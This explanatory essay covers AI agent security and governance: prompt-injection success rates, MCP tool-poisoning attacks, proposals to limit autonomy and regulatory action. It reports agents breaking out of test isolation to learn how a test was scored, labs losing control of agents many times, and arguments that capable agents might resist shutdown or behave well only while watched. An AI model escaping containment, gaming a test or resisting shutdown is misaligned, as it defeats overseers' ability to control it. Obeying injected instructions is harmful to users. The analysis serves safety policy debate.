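An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants, and it depends heavily on the test. For the July 2025 release, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave the share of attacks that the model resisted, so the table below subtracts that share from 100%. Anthropic published rates for Claude for Chrome when it opened the pilot that August. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported OpenAI's figure for a much newer model. The Claude Code results come from *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) and The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. They concern "auto mode", which replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check.

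| Agent or model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025, model alone | Artificial web pages with stray instructions or attempts at data theft | 0.5% |
| | Similar attacks in the visual browser, based on testers' discoveries | 5% |
| | Theft of data already in the conversation | 22% |
| | Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 33% |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with them |
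| Claude Code in auto mode, 2026 | 72 fixed scenarios, ten runs each | 0.00% |
| | One researcher's targeted attack, three variants, five runs each | 60–80% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in outside content | 2.87% |

The ChatGPT agent figures exclude the filters and confirmations around the model, so the product was better protected than they suggest. But on the hardest test, 33% of attacks succeeded against the new model, compared with 25% against one of its predecessors, the version of Operator built on OpenAI's o3 model. Anthropic's safeguards cut the overall attack success rate in Chrome by about half, and cut the rate for a smaller set of browser-specific attacks from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic opened the pilot to 1,000 customers even though about one in nine test attacks still worked.

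The two Claude Code results are the most instructive. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran the 72 scenarios and recorded no successful attack. Johann Rehberger, an experienced security researcher, then devised a new attack that succeeded in three or four of every five runs. Willison (2026) noted that in a few of those runs, auto mode stopped the agent from halting the harmful code. Heaton points out that both results can be honestly reported, because a fixed list covers only the attacks someone thought of in advance. The firm's result is also weaker evidence of security than it looks, because even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of 4% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

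Other tests have the same difficulty. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives models long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the company says it is the only known benchmark in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has been hijacked. PromptArmor sells security services, so it gains from alarming results, but a model that withstands every older test may still fail a more realistic one. A large collection of known attacks does not guarantee a good defence either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warned that thousands of discoveries may be one attack repeated.

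A low attack success rate may also be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, 24 attempts give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one message will probably resist a near copy, so repeating the same attack helps less than the formula implies. But an attacker can vary the wording, or put a single message on a page that thousands of agents will visit. Anthropic reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to about 1% in November 2025, and acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk.

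### If no complete fix is coming

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they dealt with SQL injection, and advised them to limit the damage a hijacked system can do. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Heaton attributes it to how language models work, and says a safety check can make it less frequent but cannot remove it.

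The usual reply is that an agent can be safe enough without being impossible to fool. People fall for scams too, and companies manage by limiting what one employee can do alone. Similarly, an attacker gains little by fooling an agent that can only read and summarise a document. Requiring the agent to ask the user before it acts also helps. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before about 91% of all actions that called for it, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate. The record so far gives this reply some support. In August 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, still ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models, but Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that known incidents were few. However, owners may not notice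 a theft, and attackers will have more reason to try as more people connect agents to their accounts.

Containment makes agents less useful, so companies are tempted to relax it. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* predicted this pressure, because agents become more useful as they get more data. For example, Anthropic made auto mode the default in mid-August 2026, which removed many of the confirmations that the argument for containment relies on. When Rehberger reported the attack, Anthropic replied that the feature was working as designed and described it as a convenience backed by a "best-effort" classifier. Rehberger advised running the agent somewhere it cannot do damage.

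A lab that waits for a complete fix may therefore never release its agent. A shorter wait can be worthwhile if the lab uses it to make attacks succeed less often, remove unnecessary permissions and let outsiders attack the product. OpenAI gave government experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT agent, and they later attacked the released version as well. An achievable standard for release is that the worst a successful attacker could do is tolerable. Meeting it depends at least as much on the agent's permissions as on its model.

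### Did MCP need wide use to expose its flaws?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and it soon became the common way to give agents the access that makes hijacking dangerous. The first version did not specify how a server should check who was connecting to it. Anthropic acknowledged this gap in the documentation and left developers to fill it. That was defensible when MCP was mainly used by programs running on one person's computer, but much less so once companies put MCP servers on the internet.

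Researchers soon found other weaknesses. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs described "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user usually does not see. A month later the firm showed that a malicious post in a public project on GitHub, the code-sharing site, could lead an agent connected through MCP to reveal the contents of its owner's private projects. This attack was an example of the lethal trifecta, and it succeeded even though each part of the system worked as intended.

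The standard's developers responded to the first gap fairly quickly. In March 2025 they added authorisation based on OAuth, the method that lets people sign in to one service through another. In June they revised it so that a permission issued for one server would not work on another. These changes control who may connect, but they do little about tool poisoning, because a properly authorised server can still send the model misleading text.

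Publishing the standard for experts to attack would probably have exposed most of its security problems before millions of people relied on it. The lack of authentication was clear from the documentation on the first day, and Invariant Labs demonstrated its attacks with test accounts, not by studying harm to customers. Defenders of early release can say that adoption drew the researchers' attention and revealed how people combined tools, which the designers could not have fully foreseen. Wide use also made the repair slower, since a new version of a standard does not update the servers already running. In July 2025, months after the first revision, the security firm Knostic found nearly 2,000 MCP servers on the public internet, and all 119 that it checked by hand gave access without authentication.

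## Which agents to release, with what limits, and who should decide

Labs that release agents early and critics who want them to wait usually agree that the public should get agents eventually and that the lab should decide when. But some researchers think nobody should build the most autonomous agents, and others want someone outside the lab to decide.

### Mitchell's case against full autonomy

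In February 2025, weeks after OpenAI released Operator, four researchers at Hugging Face proposed a limit on agents that would apply no matter how reliable they became. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
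|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the tools can do |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

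Their written definition of full autonomy adds a condition: the agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

The argument against such agents is that risk grows as people cede control. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way to do so that they did not foresee. Steps that look safe individually can also combine to cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues therefore preferred semi-autonomous agents, which leave some control with people. They said people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence too, in reply to those who hope it will solve problems such as hunger.

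They reached this view by reviewing research, news and companies' product descriptions, and asking how autonomy affects 14 values. They concluded that more autonomy increases the risks to privacy, safety and security, but can either help or harm efficiency. They did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm, so the claim that risk rises with autonomy is plausible but based on reasoning.

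The definition is harder to apply than it looks. At launch, OpenAI's Codex wrote and ran new code in a sealed cloud environment without internet access. It was fully autonomous according to the table but not according to the written definition, because the sealed environment was a predefined constraint. The written definition gives the more sensible answer, since the first Codex could do little more harm than damage a copy of the user's code.

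Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, can access their owners' apps and laptops, so they can do far more damage. But they too have limits, such as read-only access when they have no assignment, and OpenAI could reasonably say they aren't fully autonomous. An agent that could only make bank transfers would rank as even less autonomous, yet it could empty an account without writing any code. An agent's danger probably depends more on what it can access and whether anyone can undo its actions than on whether it writes code.

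The definition also depends on the constraints holding. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but they got out. An agent designed to be semi-autonomous can become closer to fully autonomous when it finds a gap in its constraints.

Keeping a person in control does not help much if that person approves everything. Suppose an agent asks its owner for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The owner will see a harmful request about once every 20 days, and may well have stopped reading the requests by then. Mitchell and colleagues recognised part of this problem, noting that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is usually right.

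Their main historical example shows that a useful human check needs independent information. In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. Someone approving an agent's request often has only the agent's own account of what it is about to do. If agents asked for approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, their owners would have more time to check independently. Dots' auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode reduce the number of requests, but they do so by giving some of the decisions to another automated system.

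### Bengio's alternative: AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, would go further than Mitchell. He and his colleagues argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that developers should focus on highly capable AI with no goals of its own.

Their argument starts with the claim that goals become dangerous in a very capable system. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, gains resources and avoids interference. A sufficiently capable agent might therefore resist being switched off even if nobody had given it a hostile aim. A system that knew just as much but had no goals would not have this reason to resist.

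The next premise is that developers cannot reliably give an agent the goals they intend. A model trained to imitate people may pick up self-preservation and deceit along with useful skills, and a model trained to win approval may learn to give answers that only look right. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this premise, since learning how the test was scored might have helped the agents do well, but OpenAI did not want them to do it. The break-in is much weaker evidence that agents will seek power or try to preserve themselves. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect result when OpenAI later tested whether it stayed within an authorised target, which suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour. Bengio would answer that a more capable agent might behave well only while it was being tested, and that one failure by such an agent could be irreversible.

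The last premise is that people can get much of the benefit of AI without agents. Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would generate possible theories to explain observations and estimate how probable each one is. The other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the evidence but make different predictions about a new drug, the answer should reflect those differences instead of confidently following one theory. The system would also treat a written claim as evidence that somebody made it, without assuming it is true.

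A Scientist AI could help researchers choose experiments, but it could not book a flight. It could still check an agent that books flights. The agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and ordinary software would block the action if that probability was too high.

One objection is that a little added software could turn the predictor into an agent. A program could query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. Bengio accepts that people could misuse the system this way, and says technical safety has to go together with rules on who may use powerful AI and how. So "non-agentic" describes the predictor, but not necessarily what people build with it. An agent built this way would still differ from today's agents, because any goal would have to come from the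 person who built the program.

Another objection is that rivals will build agents anyway, since customers want AI to do work, not just make predictions. Bengio replies that the Scientist AI could guard those agents and speed up research into making them safe, and that governments should cooperate to restrain the race. But the Scientist AI can guard agents only if developers install it and accept the delay and expense. Labs do sometimes accept such burdens. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

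Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. In January 2026 it announced a board that included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Bengio told Fortune he had become much more optimistic about finding a technical solution. LawZero had not yet demonstrated a Scientist AI as capable as the leading labs' models, so it is still unclear whether a system without goals can match them, and the case for it rests mostly on theory.

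### Marcus's call for a recall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wants companies to withdraw agents they already sell. On 10 October 2026, a day after news broke of Claude's unintended actions on real websites, he published *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market, now*. He had long thought that OpenAI was handling such incidents badly, and similar incidents at Anthropic convinced him that no current agent could be trusted. He wrote that the agents should come off the market "just like a car with defective brakes" until companies can fix them.

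The comparison with cars is strongest on consent. A driver may accept the risk of bad brakes, but pedestrians have not agreed to it, and outsiders have not agreed to the risks of someone else's agent. A carmaker also cannot excuse a known fault by pointing out that most journeys end safely.

The incidents that prompted Marcus's call for a recall happened in testing and internal use, so withdrawing customers' agents would not have prevented them. This weakens his case, but he can fairly reply that the products sometimes use the same models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, though with more safeguards. Regulators would need to know how well those safeguards work before ordering a recall.

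The scale of the harm is also unclear. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), Marcus pointed to an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents across several companies. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus reasonably asked about the rest, since even a small share of that total could be a serious number. But the total is not a measure of how dangerous a particular product is.

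A car recall normally ends with a repair, but prompt injection has no complete fix, so a recall of all open-ended agents with internet access could become a permanent ban. It would be easier to defend a narrower recall, in which a regulator makes a lab withdraw one power, such as sending email without approval, until the lab shows that it has dealt with a specific fault. The agent could keep working in the meantime, and the lab would know what it had to prove.

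Marcus has also made proposals less drastic than a recall. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), he repeated his call for independent scientific panels to review AI as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines. He objected that chief executives with "enormous financial conflicts of interest" now decide what to release. In an interview for PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he suggested something closer to financial regulation, with required practices that change as knowledge improves. For instance, companies would have to monitor their agents and make sure their isolated test environments work.

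### What the governance proposals would require

OpenAI had published its own list well before it released an agent. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed seven practices:

- test whether the agent suits the task;
- limit its actions and require approval for important ones;
- give it cautious default behaviour;
- let users see what it is doing;
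- monitor it automatically;
- make its actions traceable to someone;
- make sure that people can always stop it.

They divided these duties among the company that develops the model, the company that builds a product with it, and the user. They also argued that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for any direct harm that goes uncompensated. Many of the practices, including confirmations and stop buttons, are now normal in the labs' products. But the list included no standard for how reliable an agent must be before release, and OpenAI offered it as a basis for discussion, so a company that ignored it would face no penalty.

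*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) examined what outsiders can see of agents through identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Identifiers show a website that it is dealing with an agent and who is behind it. The Australian Medicare breach, which OpenAI took 12 weeks to report to the responsible agency, shows why these measures could matter. A log would have shown what the agent took, and an identifier on its requests would have let anyone who noticed the intrusion contact OpenAI immediately.

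Logs and identifiers both have drawbacks. A full log of an agent that handles someone's email records details about that person's life and about everyone who writes to them. An attacker can leave the identifier off their agent. Websites could treat unidentified agents with more suspicion, but they would first have to recognise them as agents.

ChatGPT agent already has a fairly strong identifier. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the agent cryptographically signs every web request, so a website can check that the request came from OpenAI's service. But outsiders still have to guess about much of its conduct. The Index's researchers were "unsure" whether the agent complied with existing standards, and they found no rules written specifically for it about how to behave on other people's websites. They also found no known incidents, though some may have occurred without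 being publicly reported.

Such gaps were common. The 2025 edition of the index, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covered 30 agents from many companies. The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. The companies may have run tests without publishing them, but customers cannot compare the products without this information, and a regulator who wanted to set a minimum standard would have little to start from. The researchers can report the gaps but cannot force a company to respond.

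Governments have begun to write guidance specifically for agents. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework that recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access, decide which actions need human approval, and keep people accountable for the results. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too much. In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative to develop standards for agents, including their security and identity. Neither the framework nor the initiative creates legal duties.

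Binding rules mostly apply to powerful AI models in general. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers loss of control and incident response, which are relevant to agents, but a law about models may not cover faults that come from an agent's permissions or the apps it connects to.

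In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI called on governments to set safety and security requirements and to strengthen public institutions that can evaluate models before release. Such institutions would not necessarily have the power to stop a release, which would matter most when a lab and its evaluators disagreed. Marcus's comparison with the FDA would imply that power, because a company cannot normally sell a new medicine in the United States without the agency's approval.

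### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

For now, OpenAI makes these decisions itself, under stricter rules than before. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out three stages: internal research use, everyday use by staff, and release to customers. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

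OpenAI treats the move from research to staff use as a major change in risk. The model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computing systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, described the tests OpenAI runs before staff use begins. Some check for specific failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, much as Deployment Simulation does. OpenAI also checks whether its monitors can detect misbehaviour, which is easier when a model writes out its reasoning.

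Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts that monitors raised during staff use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. OpenAI now requires evidence of safety even before its own staff can connect a model to the outside world, which addresses a weakness in the case for waiting.

The reviews can delay releases. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI counts GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it has held back for safety, and accepts that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases. But the company sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company began rewriting in August, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. 日本時事新聞 described much the same internal oversight in November. Outside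 testers can supply evidence, but they have no veto in either account.

OpenAI also wants to develop safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that goal "aspirational" and doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines concern training, so they would not be enough to establish whether an agent is ready for customers.

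A safety case would be most useful if someone outside the lab could challenge it. For example, a developer might argue that a hijacked agent cannot send data out, and an independent reviewer could look for a route the developer missed, as Rehberger did with Claude Code. Without such a reviewer, a safety case may still improve the lab's thinking, but the public has to trust the lab's conclusion.

### California's suit against OpenAI

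On 16 November 2026, two days before OpenAI published its account of the reviews, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

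California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The state still has to prove these allegations.

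OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, also quotes the company's objection that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major lab has found. That may be a fair point about policy, but other labs' incidents would not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

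The state wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return any money it obtained improperly. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but at that total, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the penalties.

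The case is a fairly simple test of who is responsible for harm caused by an agent, because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and chose their safeguards, and no customer gave a careless instruction or clicked "approve". Smalley reports that the state contrasts OpenAI's public models, which have safeguards, with its research models, from which the company removes them. A win for California would therefore put pressure on labs to contain agents they have not released. It would settle much less about a customer's agent that sends a harmful email, because a court might then have to divide responsibility among the lab, the company that built the app and the owner who gave the agent access.
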